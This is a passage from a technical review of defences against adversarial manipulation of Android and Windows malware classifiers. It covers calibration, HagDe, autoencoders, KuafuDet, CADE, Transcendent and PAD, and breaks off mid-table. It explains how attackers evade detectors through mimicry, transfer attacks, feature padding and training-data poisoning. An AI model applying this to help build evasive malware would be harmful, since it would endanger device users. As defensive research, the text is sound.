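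They built 24 classifiers by combining four neural network designs with six calibration options. A classifier is well calibrated if, among the files to which it gives a malware probability of 0.8, about 80% are malicious. DeepDrebin uses Drebin's yes/no features, and MultimodalNN uses five kinds of features from the manifest, the code and the app's native libraries. DeepDroid takes the sequence of low-level instructions as input, and Droidetec takes the sequence of function calls. The calibration options included no calibration, averaging ten separately trained networks, leaving dropout on after training as Feinman and colleagues did, and variational Bayesian inference, which learns a distribution for each weight instead of a single value.

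As their measure of doubt they used entropy:

entropy = −[ p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) ]

Here p is the predicted probability of malware. With logarithms to base 2, entropy is 1 at p = 0.5, where both classes are predicted to be equally likely, and about 0.08 at p = 0.99. The defender discards any verdict with entropy above a threshold τ. Li and colleagues varied τ and measured accuracy on the remaining files.

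On test apps from the same collection as the training data, all 24 classifiers were more than 98% accurate. On apps from another source, almost all of them malicious, accuracy dropped to between 53% and 83%. The uncalibrated networks gave many of these apps an entropy of zero, so changing τ made little difference to them. Calibration helped, and DeepDrebin with variational inference did best.

The drift test was harder. Li and colleagues trained on apps from 2014 and tested month by month on apps from 2015 and 2016. Performance fell steadily, and even the most robust combination had an accuracy of only about 80%, with the benign and malicious classes weighted equally. Most classifiers remained confident as they became less accurate, still giving most apps a low entropy. A threshold on entropy would therefore have set aside only some of the errors.

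For the attack test, Li and colleagues trained a substitute for DeepDrebin, manipulated 1,100 malicious apps to evade the substitute, and tested all the classifiers on the manipulated apps. This is a transfer attack, made without access to the classifiers under test. The table gives the range of accuracy across the six calibration methods, where accuracy is the percentage of malicious apps still labelled malicious.

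| Design | No attack | Strongest gradient-based attack | Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | 96.0–96.6 | 0 | 64.6–69.9 |
| MultimodalNN | 96.8–97.8 | 0 | 84.3–89.6 |
| DeepDroid | 87.3–95.0 | 84.0–93.6 | 82.0–92.8 |
| Droidetec | 98.1–99.2 | 66.0–80.9 | 88.8–96.2 |

The classifiers were also certain of their wrong answers, so a defender could not have set these apps aside as uncertain. For five of the six calibration methods, the average squared error was 1.000, the worst possible value, which requires a malware probability of practically zero for every app. The remaining method, which rescales the probabilities after training, did hardly better. Entropy is close to zero for all these apps, the same as for the clearest benign software, so no usable threshold would flag them, even though the attack was not designed to defeat an uncertainty check.

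DeepDroid and Droidetec held up better, but Li and colleagues had not found an effective way to attack them directly. The manipulated apps targeted Drebin's features, which the other two designs don't use. The result therefore supports combining different kinds of features more than it shows that either design is robust.

### HagDe: measuring the response to small changes

The most developed detector of this family for malware is HagDe ("Harnessing Attack Generativity for Defense Enhancement"), which Zhang, Gao and colleagues designed specifically for Android (*Fighting Fire with Fire*, 2025). It builds on the observation that an attack tool stops altering an app once the classifier labels it benign, since further changes take effort and increase the risk of breaking the app. The manipulated app should therefore lie just on the benign side of the decision boundary, the line in feature space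 where the label changes, and altering it slightly should make the classifier label it malicious again. Ordinary apps should mostly lie further away. HagDe tries to exploit this clustering near the boundary, which Rullo noted as a weakness of adversarial training.

The method has three stages.

1. **Substitute model.** To know which direction to push, the defender needs the gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each feature on the model's output. Many malware classifiers use random forests or support vector machines, from which HagDe cannot obtain a gradient in the way it can from a neural network. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a small neural network, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, to reproduce the labels that the real classifier gives.

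2. **Fifteen steps that raise the loss.** The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the substitute gives to its own initial label. The detector adds a tiny random change to the app's features and then repeatedly moves them a distance of 0.032 in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It records the loss before the first step and after each of the fifteen.

3. **Classification.** A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reads the sequence of losses and labels the app manipulated or normal. This replaces a hand-set threshold, but it means that the forest, too, has to learn from examples of manipulated apps.

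The second stage can be written as δᵢ = δᵢ₋₁ + 0.032 · g / ‖g‖, where δ is the total change so far and g is the gradient of the loss. HagDe changes only the feature list, so nobody has to rebuild a working app. For Drebin, the altered lists do not correspond to any app. The fifteen steps together move the list a distance of at most about 0.49, whereas changing a single feature from 0 to 1 moves it a distance of 1. The probe measures the substitute model's slope and confidence near the app, but not how many real changes would reverse the label.

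Suppose, as an invented example, that the substitute labels two apps benign, one with probability 0.55 and the other with 0.99, and that each step lowers the log-odds of that label, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 0.2. Over the fifteen steps, the first app's loss rises from 0.60 to 2.86 and the second's from 0.01 to 0.18. The random forest can easily tell these two sequences of losses apart. But a malicious app would produce the second sequence if its author had kept modifying it until the probability reached 0.99 and each step also lowered its log-odds by 0.2.

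### What HagDe achieved

Zhang and colleagues collected 15,356 Android apps from 2016 to 2020, including 7,423 malware apps, and used 80% to train the substitutes. They then ran four attack tools on 400 random malware samples and kept the successful results. Two of the tools, AdvDroidZero and BagAmmo, search for a successful change by repeatedly submitting apps to the classifier. The other two, HIV-CW and HIV-JSMA, use gradients. The targets were versions of Drebin and of MaMaDroid, a classifier that represents an app by how often calls to one group of functions lead to calls to another. The attacks and targets formed 15 combinations, which the researchers call attack patterns.

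The test data contained equal numbers of manipulated and normal apps. The main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are manipulated) and recall (the share of manipulated apps that the detector flags). The table gives the average F1 in percent for each attack tool, calculated from the published results, and the average over all 15 patterns.

| Detector | AdvDroidZero | BagAmmo | HIV-CW | HIV-JSMA | All 15 patterns |
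|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 65.4 | 62.7 | 72.4 | 30.6 | 57.3 |
| Density plus uncertainty | 76.2 | 61.5 | 65.2 | 67.5 | 67.0 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 78.8 | 82.1 | 84.2 | 90.5 | 84.2 |
| HagDe | 88.5 | 90.7 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 92.9 |

On a balanced test set, a detector that flags every app gets an F1 of 66.7% (50% precision, 100% recall). Feature squeezing did worse than that on average. Density plus uncertainty did about the same, but its accuracy was 70%, compared with 50% for flagging every app, so it could tell some of the apps apart. HagDe had the highest F1 in 14 of the 15 patterns, and LID beat it on one BagAmmo pattern, 96.6% to 94.7%. Feeding the LID and HagDe scores into one model raised the average F1 slightly, to 94.2%.

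Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of feature squeezing to malware features being discrete, but their results don't support this well. Only two of the 15 patterns involve Drebin's yes/no features, and feature squeezing did better on those two than on its overall average. Its F1 of zero came from a version of MaMaDroid, whose features are probabilities. The number of features also seems to matter. Density plus uncertainty reached 92.7% against HIV-CW on the version of MaMaDroid with 121 features, but only 32.5% on the one with more than 135,000.

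The comparison also favours HagDe in some ways. All the older methods ran on the same small substitute network rather than the deeper networks they were designed for, and Ma and colleagues had found that LID separates manipulated images better in deeper layers. Zhang and colleagues chose the number and size of the steps on the same data as the main results, but performance had levelled off by then, so this probably made little difference. More importantly, they trained and tested the random forest separately on each pattern, by tenfold cross-validation, so it always trained on samples from the attack it would face. They do not report how a forest trained on BagAmmo performs against AdvDroidZero.

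In patterns with gradient-based attacks, such as HIV-JSMA on one version of MaMaDroid, HagDe's F1 was above 95% with no steps, when the forest used only the initial loss. That loss measures the substitute's confidence in its label, so here HagDe works mainly as a check on confidence. The steps helped more against BagAmmo.

Zhang and colleagues also examined 40 false alarms and found that many were benign apps that behave somewhat like malware and so lie close to the classifier's decision boundary. One was a security app that asked for 45 permissions. HagDe flags apps about which the classifier is nearly undecided, which can happen without manipulation. It reached 93.1% precision on data in which half the apps were manipulated, a share few defenders will encounter.

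HagDe took about 25 seconds on a graphics processor to process 1,000 apps with Drebin's features, and density plus uncertainty took about six minutes. These times exclude feature extraction, which the classifier needs anyway.

### The argument about adaptive attackers

HagDe depends on the attacker stopping early. Feinman and colleagues showed in 2017 how much an uncertainty score can degrade when the attacker continues. Zhang and colleagues could have run the same experiment on HagDe by letting each tool continue after its first success and measuring the F1 again. They discuss this attacker but did not run the test, and they give three reasons why continuing would not help.

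One obstacle to moving an app further from the boundary is lack of feedback. Tools such as AdvDroidZero adjust their changes according to the classifier's answers, but once an app has evaded the classifier, every further answer is "benign". The attacker can't tell which changes move the app further from the boundary and which do nothing. This applies to an attacker who only uses the labels directly. However, an attacker who can submit many apps could train a model similar to HagDe's substitute, which learns from the classifier's labels alone and measures how close an app is to the boundary well enough for the whole defence to rely on it.

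The 2021 study by Li and colleagues partly supports this. Apps manipulated against a substitute for DeepDrebin always evaded DeepDrebin and MultimodalNN, which labelled them benign with almost complete confidence. But DeepDroid detected at least 84% of them and Droidetec at least 66%, so an attacker would probably need to know roughly which features the target uses. All four designs were neural networks, and it is uncertain whether the result carries over to the random forests and support vector machines in HagDe's experiments. Some attacks also have a parameter that sets how far past the boundary to go. Feinman and colleagues describe one in Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack, the basis of HIV-CW, but Zhang and colleagues report no results for different values of it.

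They also argue that each additional change increases the risk of damaging the app, because editing its manifest or code can make it crash or impossible to rebuild. That makes the attack harder, but a malware author can discard the broken versions before submitting anything. Li and colleagues rebuilt 1,100 of 1,112 malicious apps for each of their two attacks, so rebuilding rarely failed, though they do not report running every app to check that it still worked. Pierazzi and colleagues' attack inserted whole slices of working code, which shows that large changes are feasible.

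Zhang and colleagues' remaining reason is that more changes leave more traces. BagAmmo adds many blocks of error-handling code, which a defender could count, and AdvDroidZero inserts meaningless code with disordered names. But finding these traces would require a separate detector, which they did not build. It would be specific to these two tools, and nobody has measured how many benign apps it would flag. Developers who protect their code with a tool like DexGuard may also end up with disordered names.

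Zhang and colleagues' own discussion of mimicry is the best evidence against their argument. An attacker who copies benign software does not need to find the boundary. Zhang and colleagues concede that the more confidently the classifier labels such an app benign, the further it lies from the boundary, and the more likely HagDe is to miss it. This also weakens the point about feedback, since copying moves malware away from the boundary without any feedback from the classifier. They reply that close imitation requires transplanting a lot of code and makes the app noticeably larger, and they plan to add features that would detect this. They did not include a mimicry attack among the 15 patterns, so it is unknown how much imitation an attacker would need.

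## Comparing a sample with a model of normal software

HagDe and the other scores in the previous section come from the classifier, so an attacker who makes the classifier confident in a wrong label also distorts the score. Another group of detectors learns what ordinary software looks like and flags any file that does not fit. In principle, the defender needs a large collection of ordinary files but no examples of manipulation, which would avoid the main weakness of detectors trained on known attacks.

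### Autoencoders and reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses a file's feature list into a much shorter list of numbers, called an embedding, and the decoder tries to rebuild the original list from it. The embedding is too short to store every feature separately, so the network has to learn which features usually occur together. If a defender trains it only on benign apps, it learns the combinations that benign apps contain and tends to rebuild other combinations badly. A detector can then use the difference between the original and rebuilt lists, called the reconstruction error, as its score.

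A variational autoencoder adds randomness. For each number in the embedding, the encoder gives an average μ and a spread σ, and the decoder works from a value drawn at random around μ. Training minimises

loss = reconstruction error + KL( N(μ, σ²) ‖ N(0, 1) )

N is a normal distribution, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard normal distribution. This second term discourages the network from storing each training app at its own isolated point, so nearby embeddings decode to similar apps.

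For yes/no features, the usual reconstruction error is

error = −Σ [ xᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is 1 if the app has feature i and 0 if it does not, and pᵢ is the decoder's probability that the app has it. The table shows the calculation for three imaginary apps and four features. Each cell gives xᵢ, with pᵢ in brackets.

| App | Camera | Photo storage | Contacts | Sending texts | Error |
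|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| benign photo app | 1 (0.9) | 1 (0.9) | 0 (0.1) | 0 (0.1) | 0.42 |
| malware posing as a photo app | 1 (0.9) | 1 (0.9) | 0 (0.1) | 1 (0.1) | 2.62 |
| the same malware with contacts added | 1 (0.9) | 1 (0.9) | 1 (0.8) | 1 (0.8) | 0.66 |

With a threshold of 1, the detector flags only the second app, which nobody had manipulated. Photo apps rarely send texts, and the autoencoder responds to this unusual combination whatever its cause. The detector misses the third app because the attacker, by adding one feature and removing none, made it resemble a photo-messaging app, in which sending texts is normal.

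*Robust Android Malware Detection against Adversarial Example Attacks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) pairs a variational autoencoder with a multi-layer perceptron, an ordinary neural network made of dense layers. Zhang and colleagues group this design with defences that strengthen the classifier itself rather than those that detect manipulated inputs. The distinction is not sharp, because an autoencoder can also serve as the detector g in the combined decision rule and flag files that the other network classifies as benign.

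Using both networks makes sense if they fail on different files. An attacker who adds whichever features most lower the perceptron's malware score will often produce combinations that no benign app has, which raises the reconstruction error. An attacker who copies all of a benign app's features lowers both the malware score and the reconstruction error.

An autoencoder can also repair a file's feature list before an existing classifier labels it. The one in *MalPurifier* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) learns to turn manipulated feature lists back into the originals. Zhou and colleagues report accuracy above 90.91% against 37 attacks that alter feature values. However, the method doesn't alert an analyst to tampering. It also trains on malware manipulated at strengths from zero to the worst case, so it loses the advantage of learning from ordinary files alone.

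### KuafuDet's search for disguised malware

*Automated Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2017) compares apps directly with one another. Its system, KuafuDet, classifies Android apps by 195 features. Of these, 175 are permissions, function calls and similar items, and 20 are sequences of calls that make up a behaviour, such as preparing and queueing a download. A second component, the camouflage detector, looks for disguised malware among the apps the classifier accepted.

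Chen and colleagues examined malware that an earlier classifier missed. One sample, a version of an office app, declared seven permissions that its code never used. When the researchers deleted those declarations, the classifier labelled the app malicious. A repackaged copy of WhatsApp contained benign code that played no part in how the program worked. These cases show that padding can change a verdict on real malware, but not that the malware's developers added it for that purpose. They also cite a finding that more than half of Android apps ask for more permissions than they need.

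The camouflage detector works in four steps.

1. It takes the apps that lie farthest from the classifier's decision boundary, both the most clearly benign and the most clearly malicious. Chen and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with these.
2. It compares other apps with these reference apps by three measures. The simplest, the Jaccard index, divides the number of features two apps share by the number that occur in either. If an app has 30 features, a reference app has 40 and they share 20, the index is 20/50, or 0.4.
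3. It picks out an app as suspected malware if any of the three measures falls between a lower and an upper threshold. Disguised malware should show strong traces of both kinds of software, which is presumably why they chose a range.
4. It relabels the suspects as malicious and retrains the classifier on them.

The table gives the percentage of malware each classifier missed. The support vector machine and random forest are the same kinds of model as in earlier sections, and the nearest-neighbour classifier labels an app according to the most similar training apps.

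| Classifier | No attack | Strongest attack, no camouflage detector | Strongest attack, with camouflage detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 4.9 | 62.6 | 12.6 |
| Random forest | 2.5 | 55.9 | 14.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 3.4 | 45.4 | 11.6 |

The detector undid most of the damage, although the classifiers still missed between two and a half and six times as much malware as they did without an attack. The attack was poisoning, in which the attacker plants altered samples in the training data, so the figures mostly measure how well the method cleans up a training set. That is easier than judging one new file on arrival, because the defender can take time to compare many samples and retrain.

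The attack was also oblivious, since it used a version of JSMA that ignores similarity to the reference apps. Chen and colleagues do consider an attacker who knows about the check and must keep the overlap with the reference apps below a threshold. They argue that finding the largest set of features that meets this condition is an open mathematical problem. But the attacker doesn't need the largest set, only one that evades both components.

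The reference apps are another weak point. The 2021 study of uncertainty in Android classifiers found manipulated apps that a classifier labelled benign with near-total confidence. Such apps could end up among the "most clearly benign" examples that the detector relies on.

### CADE and Transcendent

Drift detectors address concept drift by picking out new files that differ from the classifier's training data, so that analysts can check them and the vendor can retrain the classifier. Manipulated files might also differ from the training data, so a defender could hope to detect them with the same tool. Two well-known drift detectors for malware are CADE (2021) and Transcendent (2022), a refinement of an earlier system called Transcend. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tests whether attackers can evade each detector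 together with a classifier.

CADE uses a contrastive autoencoder. Besides rebuilding the feature list, this network learns to place files of the same class close together in the embedding and files of different classes far apart. For each class i, CADE computes the centre, which is the average embedding of its training files, and the median distance mᵢ of those files from it. Yang and colleagues give the score of a new file at distance dᵢ from the centre as

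anomalyᵢ = |dᵢ − mᵢ| / (b · mᵢ)

where b is a constant. The file's overall drift score is the smallest of its anomaly scores, so a file counts as strongly drifted only if it is far from every class.

Transcendent relies on conformal prediction, a statistical method that ranks a new case against known ones. For each class, it computes a p-value, the share of that class's training files that are at least as dissimilar to the class as the new file is. The file's credibility is the p-value of the class the classifier predicted, and its confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value of any other class. Transcendent multiplies the two and treats a low product as a sign of drift.

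Suppose a classifier has 1,000 benign and 1,000 malicious training apps and labels a new app benign. If 400 of the benign apps are at least as dissimilar to the benign class as the new app is, its credibility is 0.40. If 20 of the malicious apps are at least as dissimilar to the malicious class as the new app is, its confidence is 0.98, and the product of the two is 0.392. For a second app, also labelled benign, the counts are 30 benign apps and 100 malicious ones. Its credibility is 0.03 and its confidence is 0.90, so the product is 0.027 and the second app appears to have drifted much further.

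The p-value depends on how dissimilarity is measured. In the version that Yang and colleagues tested, a linear support vector machine draws a boundary between benign and malicious files, either in a contrastive autoencoder's embedding or in the classifier's last hidden layer. The farther a file lies on a class's side of the boundary, the more similar it is considered to that class. With only two classes, moving a file deeper into the benign side can never lower its credibility as benign software or its confidence. Transcendent therefore behaves much like the uncertainty scores in the previous section, which also rate files far from the boundary as reliable.

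### Unusual files and manipulated files

All these detectors measure how unusual a file is, but benign files can be unusual too. For instance, an app built with a new programming framework may look like nothing in the training data. *BIDO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists both code obfuscation and concept drift as sources of files that deviate significantly from a detector's training data, so deviation alone doesn't show which one is the cause.

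A manipulated file can look ordinary if it closely mimics normal software, and the same mimicry would get it past HagDe. Zhou and colleagues describe a related problem with their purifier. The features of adversarial malware are so similar to those of benign software that the purifier may mistake clean files for manipulated ones and "restore" them to a malicious form.

Flagging unusual files also takes up analysts' time. In one of the two collections that Yang and colleagues tested, the month of new apps contains 406 malicious and 3,697 benign ones. If analysts inspect the 500 most drifted apps, at least 94 will be benign, even if the detector ranks every malicious app first.

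### Attacking a classifier and a drift detector together

Yang and colleagues used Bodmas, a collection of Windows programs, and Androzoo, a collection of Android apps. The defender trains a neural network classifier and a drift detector on files up to September 2019 for Bodmas and from 2019 for Androzoo. Two months after the training data end, analysts inspect that month's 500 most drifted files and block any malware among them. An attack succeeds if the classifier labels the file benign and the file is less drifted than all 500 inspected files.

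The attacker knows a random 10% of the benign and 10% of the malicious training files and trains two substitute models on them. One imitates the classifier, and the attacker uses it to search for a change that makes malware look benign to a classifier. The other is a contrastive autoencoder, which the attacker uses to search for a change that moves malware towards the benign centre of the embedding. In both cases the attacker applies a single change to every malware sample. Changes tailored to individual samples gave similar results.

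The attacker can only increase feature values. On Bodmas, 17 of the 2,381 features can change without damaging the file or its function. On Androzoo, the attacker can switch on any of the 16,978 yes/no features, but chooses only from the 200 or 1,000 that best separate the classes in the known data. Yang and colleagues altered feature lists and did not rebuild files, so the results do not account for side-effect features.

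Larger changes generally worked better against the classifier alone. The table gives the percentage of malware that the classifier labelled benign, averaged over 30 runs. The Bodmas limits apply to feature values scaled from 0 to 1, and the autoencoder column is for the smaller of the two designs tested.

| Collection | Limit on the change | Substitute classifier | Substitute autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
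| Bodmas | 0.25 | 77.7 | 78.5 |
| Bodmas | 0.5 | 97.6 | 92.5 |
| Bodmas | 1 | 100 | 95.6 |
| Androzoo | 50 of 200 features | 72.1 | 72.2 |
| Androzoo | 100 of 200 features | 74.3 | 73.6 |
| Androzoo | 200 of 1,000 features | 98.3 | 95.3 |
| Androzoo | 500 of 1,000 features | 98.9 | 95.4 |

Once CADE was added, making an already large change larger could reduce the share of malware that evaded both CADE and the classifier. On Androzoo, this share dropped for some substitutes when the attacker went from 50 to 100 features, then rose again at 1,000. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to unusually large feature values in heavily altered files. The autoencoder's training data contained nothing like these values, so it placed the files far from the benign centre. Changes computed on the substitute classifier lost effectiveness faster than those computed on the substitute autoencoder, because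 only the latter are designed to move files toward the centre.

The order reversed against Transcendent when it also worked on an autoencoder's embedding. Large changes computed on the substitute classifier could do better than those computed on the substitute autoencoder, because they push a file away from the decision boundary, which Transcendent uses as a sign that a file is ordinary.

The difference arises because CADE measures distance from a point and Transcendent measures distance from a boundary. An invented example with a one-number embedding illustrates this. The boundary is at 0, the benign centre at 2 and the malicious centre at −2, and the median distance from each centre is 0.5. With b set to 1, CADE flags scores above 5, and Transcendent flags products below 0.05. The Transcendent products are calculated assuming that 1% of benign training files lie at or below 0.5, half lie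 at or below 2, and none lies above 10, and that the malicious files are distributed as their mirror image.

| Position of the altered malware | CADE score | Transcendent product | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, just past the boundary | 2 | 0.01 | Transcendent |
| 2, at the benign centre | 1 | 0.50 | neither |
| 10, far beyond the centre | 15 | 1.00 | CADE |

A defender could run both detectors and catch the first and third files. The second would still get through, as would a careful imitation of benign software, which would look like the second file to both detectors.

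Transcendent did much worse on Bodmas when it used the classifier's last hidden layer instead of the autoencoder's embedding. Yang and colleagues argue that this is because only the autoencoder is trained to keep benign and malicious files far apart, so an attacker has less distance to cover in the classifier's layer.

The fall in success against CADE is encouraging, but it reflects the attack's weakness more than the detector's strength. An attacker who optimised against the classifier and CADE together could never do worse with a higher limit, because smaller changes would still be allowed. Yang and colleagues computed each change on one substitute or the other and did not combine the two aims. Even the version that moves malware towards the benign centre, which takes account of how CADE works, is therefore only partly adaptive.

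The inspection rule makes the defence look stronger than it would be against an attacker who submits many samples. Yang and colleagues take the drift score of the 500th file in the ordinary month as a fixed cut-off and compare every altered sample with it. If an attacker submitted thousands of altered samples, many would score above the cut-off, but the analysts would still inspect only 500 files. The rest would pass unless the defender held back every file above the cut-off.

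Retraining gives the attacker another opportunity, because a vendor who adds drifted files to the training data may include some that the attacker planted. Yang and colleagues simulated this with correctly labeled benign files that carried the attacker's change, so that the retrained models would associate the change with benign software. Against the classifier alone, at the smallest limits and with the substitute classifier, the attack's success rate rose from 77.7% to 85.5% on Bodmas with 1,000 planted files, and from 72.1% to about 88% on Androzoo with 4,000.

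Planting more files did not always help the attacker against the drift detectors. Yang and colleagues say this is because the autoencoder must rebuild each planted file accurately, so it spreads the files out when the space near the benign centre is crowded. Their measurements only partly support this explanation. For one combination of models on Bodmas, the average distance of the attacker's malware from the benign centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of planted files went from 100 to 1,000. When the defender used a larger autoencoder, the distance fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59. Yang and colleagues also assumed that every file added in retraining came from the attacker, which few real attackers could arrange.

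## Training the detector and the classifier together against attacks: PAD

Yang and colleagues did not test an attacker who searches for a single change that evades both the classifier and the detector. A defender can prepare for such an attacker by simulating one during training. The most developed attempt to do this for malware is PAD (Principled Adversarial Malware Detection), which Li and colleagues designed for Android apps. After each update to the classifier and the detector, the simulated attacker searches for altered malware that evades both, and both networks then train on the malware it finds.

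### Two networks and a joint loss

The classifier is a neural network with two hidden layers of 200 units, and it takes 10,000 yes/no features of the Drebin type as input. Its units use the ELU activation function instead of the common ReLU because the theory behind PAD requires a classifier whose slope never changes abruptly, and ReLU has a sharp corner at zero.

The manipulation detector is an input-convex neural network, or ICNN. It reads the same features x and computes each layer as

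next layer = σ( A · previous layer + B · x + b )

Here σ is the activation function, and A, B and b are learned, with no negative entries allowed in A. If σ is convex and increasing, as ELU is, this restriction makes the final score ψ a convex function of the features, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph.

The detector's basic training needs no examples of attacks. Li and colleagues make noisy copies of the training files by setting at least half of the features, chosen at random, to 1. The detector learns to give the originals low scores and the copies high ones. But a noisy copy has thousands of extra features, while an attacker may need to add only a few, so the detector learns to recognise only very large changes this way. It has to learn about subtle ones from the simulated attacker.

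The joint loss combines both networks' errors on ordinary and altered files:

minimise over θ and ϑ the average of [ F(θ, x, y) + G(ϑ, x) + β₁ · F(θ, x′, 1) + β₂ · G(ϑ, x′) ]

F is the classifier's error and G the detector's, θ and ϑ are their parameters, and β₁ and β₂ set how much the altered malware x′ counts. The simulated attacker chooses x′ to maximise

F(θ, x′, 1) − λ · ψ(x′)

The attacker tries to raise the classifier's error but incurs a penalty, weighted by λ, for raising the detector's score. Plain adversarial training has no detector, so the attacker faces no such penalty and only the classifier is trained on the resulting examples.

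Li and colleagues let the simulated attacker change any number of features. They also ignore side-effect features during training, arguing, much as Pierazzi and colleagues do, that a model with no weakness in feature space is also safe in problem space. As a result, the model also trains on alterations that no working app could have, which may reduce its accuracy on ordinary files.

### What convexity adds

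The simulated attacker improves x′ in small steps, each time moving in the direction that raises its objective fastest. A neural network's error usually has many peaks, so this search can end on a low one. A concave function, shaped like an upside-down bowl, has no such false peaks. Subtracting enough of the detector's convex score from the classifier's error can make the whole objective concave. The condition is

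λ · M > L

where L is the fastest rate at which the slope of the classifier's error can change and M is the smallest curvature of the detector's score.

In an invented example with one feature value x, the classifier's error is 2 sin x and the detector's score is x². L and M are then both 2, so the objective is concave for any λ above 1. At λ = 1.5, its only peak is at about x = 0.56, where the classifier's error is 1.07.

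The example also shows that a λ large enough to make the search easy can make the simulated attack weaker than a real one. If the detector flags scores above 1, a real attacker can go as far as x = 1, where the classifier's error is 1.68. The simulated attacker stops at x = 0.56 because λ penalizes every increase in the score, even below the threshold. It would go as far as x = 1 only if λ were about 0.54, which is too low to satisfy the condition.

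Li and colleagues derive the penalty from distributionally robust optimisation, which prepares a model for the worst population of inputs within a certain distance of the training data. In PAD, any file that the detector scores at or below τ counts as distance zero, so the attacker may use any population of files that the detector would pass. In theory, λ should take the value that gives the tightest bound on the damage, but Li and colleagues fix it at 1 during training, based on preliminary experiments.

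### The stepwise mixture of attacks

PAD can use any gradient-based attack as its simulated attacker. Li and colleagues combine three versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the feature list by a small amount at each step and keeps every value within its permitted range. PGD-ℓ1 changes only the most influential feature at each step, PGD-ℓ2 changes each feature in proportion to its influence, and PGD-ℓ∞ changes all features by the same amount.

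An earlier method, MaxMA, runs the three attacks separately and keeps the most damaging result. The stepwise mixture of attacks (SMA) chooses among them at every step. It tries a step of each attack, rounds each result to zeros and ones, calculates the attacker's objective for each, and continues from the best one. A single attack can therefore begin with a broad change and finish with a few precise ones. PAD trained against SMA is called PAD-SMA.

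The reasoning is that a model trained against an attack close to the strongest possible should also withstand weaker ones. This depends on how close SMA comes to the strongest attack, which the first of two theorems covers.

### What the guarantee covers

The first theorem compares the simulated attack with the best possible one, measuring both by the penalised objective. If the concavity condition holds, then after T steps on d features

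remaining gap ≤ initial gap × exp( −(T / d) · r )

The initial gap is the difference between the unaltered file and the best attack. The number r lies between 0 and 1 and depends on λ and on how sharply the two networks curve.

With 10,000 features, this bound is very weak. Li and colleagues give 50 steps for AT-MaxMA, a rival model trained on the same kinds of PGD attack. If PAD-SMA also used 50, the exponential would be at least 0.995, so the share of the gap that the simulated attack is guaranteed to close would be at most half a percent. Guaranteeing 99% would take at least 46,000 steps. The actual search may do much better, but the theorem does not show this.

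The concavity condition is also doubtful. It requires the detector's score to curve upwards in every direction, so that M is above zero. A detector with two hidden layers of 200 units depends only on a few hundred weighted sums of the 10,000 features. Many combinations of feature changes leave all these sums the same, so the score is flat in those directions and M is zero. A narrower theorem that excludes these directions might hold, but Li and colleagues do not prove one.

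They measured the curvature of the objective for 100 test apps from each of two datasets. On average, it was close to zero in most directions and strongly negative in some, as they had hoped. On one dataset, Malscan, it was positive in some directions, so the objective was not concave there. PAD-SMA still did well on Malscan against the gradient-based attacks they tried, so its robustness doesn't seem to depend on the theorem's conditions holding exactly.

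The second theorem shows that, over N rounds of training, the average gradient of the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, down to a floor that depends on how far the simulated attack falls short of the best one. A small gradient means that small adjustments to the network no longer reduce the loss much, but the network may still make many mistakes.

Neither theorem limits the share of manipulated malware that a real attacker could get accepted. Li and colleagues wrote in the preprint's abstract that PAD "offers convergence guarantees", but in the accepted journal version they wrote that it "encourages" them. The second wording is closer to what they proved.

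### Results on Drebin and Malscan

Li and colleagues tested PAD-SMA on two collections of Android apps. Their version of Drebin has 5,560 malicious and 42,333 benign apps, and Malscan has 11,583 malicious and 11,613 benign apps from 2011 to 2018. They split each at random into training, validation and test data, so the tests do not measure concept drift. They also dropped features that are easy to alter, such as package names.

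They compared PAD-SMA with an undefended network and six defences. Two of the defences, AT-rFGSM and AT-MaxMA, use adversarial training without a detector. Three others each add a detector described earlier: kernel density, dense-layer analysis (DLA) or an extra output class (DNN+). The sixth adds PAD's ICNN detector without training it against attacks.

Without any attack, PAD-SMA was 97.63% accurate on Drebin and 95.54% on Malscan, compared with 99.18% and 97.70% for the undefended network. The loss, at most 2.16 percentage points, comes from extra false positives. In *Principled Adversarial Malware Detection*, the notes to their published code, Li, Cui and colleagues say they did not tune the models very carefully, so other settings might do better.

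They then ran 13 oblivious and 18 adaptive attacks with τ set to flag 5% of the validation files. Accuracy here is the share of malware that the system does not accept as benign. PAD-SMA kept at least 81.18% accuracy under 30 of the 31 attacks on Drebin and at least 83.45% under 27 of the 31 on Malscan. The five exceptions were all mimicry attacks guided by ten or thirty benign apps.

The oblivious tests show that the older detectors do badly on malware because they miss attacks that change only a few features. MaxMA changes many features, and on Drebin the kernel density, DLA and untrained ICNN detectors kept more than 96% accuracy against it. SMA stops changing features as soon as the classifier is fooled, and the same three detectors kept only 28% to 32% accuracy against it, while PAD-SMA kept 94.27%.

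Seven of the 18 adaptive attacks on Drebin left PAD-SMA's accuracy at 97.64%, the same as with no attack. Five of these were "orthogonal" attacks, which try to raise the classifier's error without raising the detector's score, and to lower the detector's score without lowering the classifier's error. Li and colleagues attribute the result to the concave objective. But ordinary PGD-ℓ1 reduced accuracy to 89.72%, and it is odd that attacks designed specifically to evade detectors achieved less. The orthogonal attacks may have worked badly in this setting, in which case the number of attacks PAD-SMA withstood overstates the evidence for its robustness.

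### Whether the detector or the training does the work

Comparing three of the models gives a rough ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system at a time, though Li and colleagues did not run a separate one. ICNN has the detector without the attack training, AT-MaxMA has attack training without a detector, and PAD-SMA has both. The table gives accuracy in percent under adaptive attacks. iMaxMA runs MaxMA five times, each time from the previous result, and the number after "mimicry" is the number of benign apps the attacker copies.

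| Dataset and attack | Undefended | Detector only | Attack training only | PAD-SMA |
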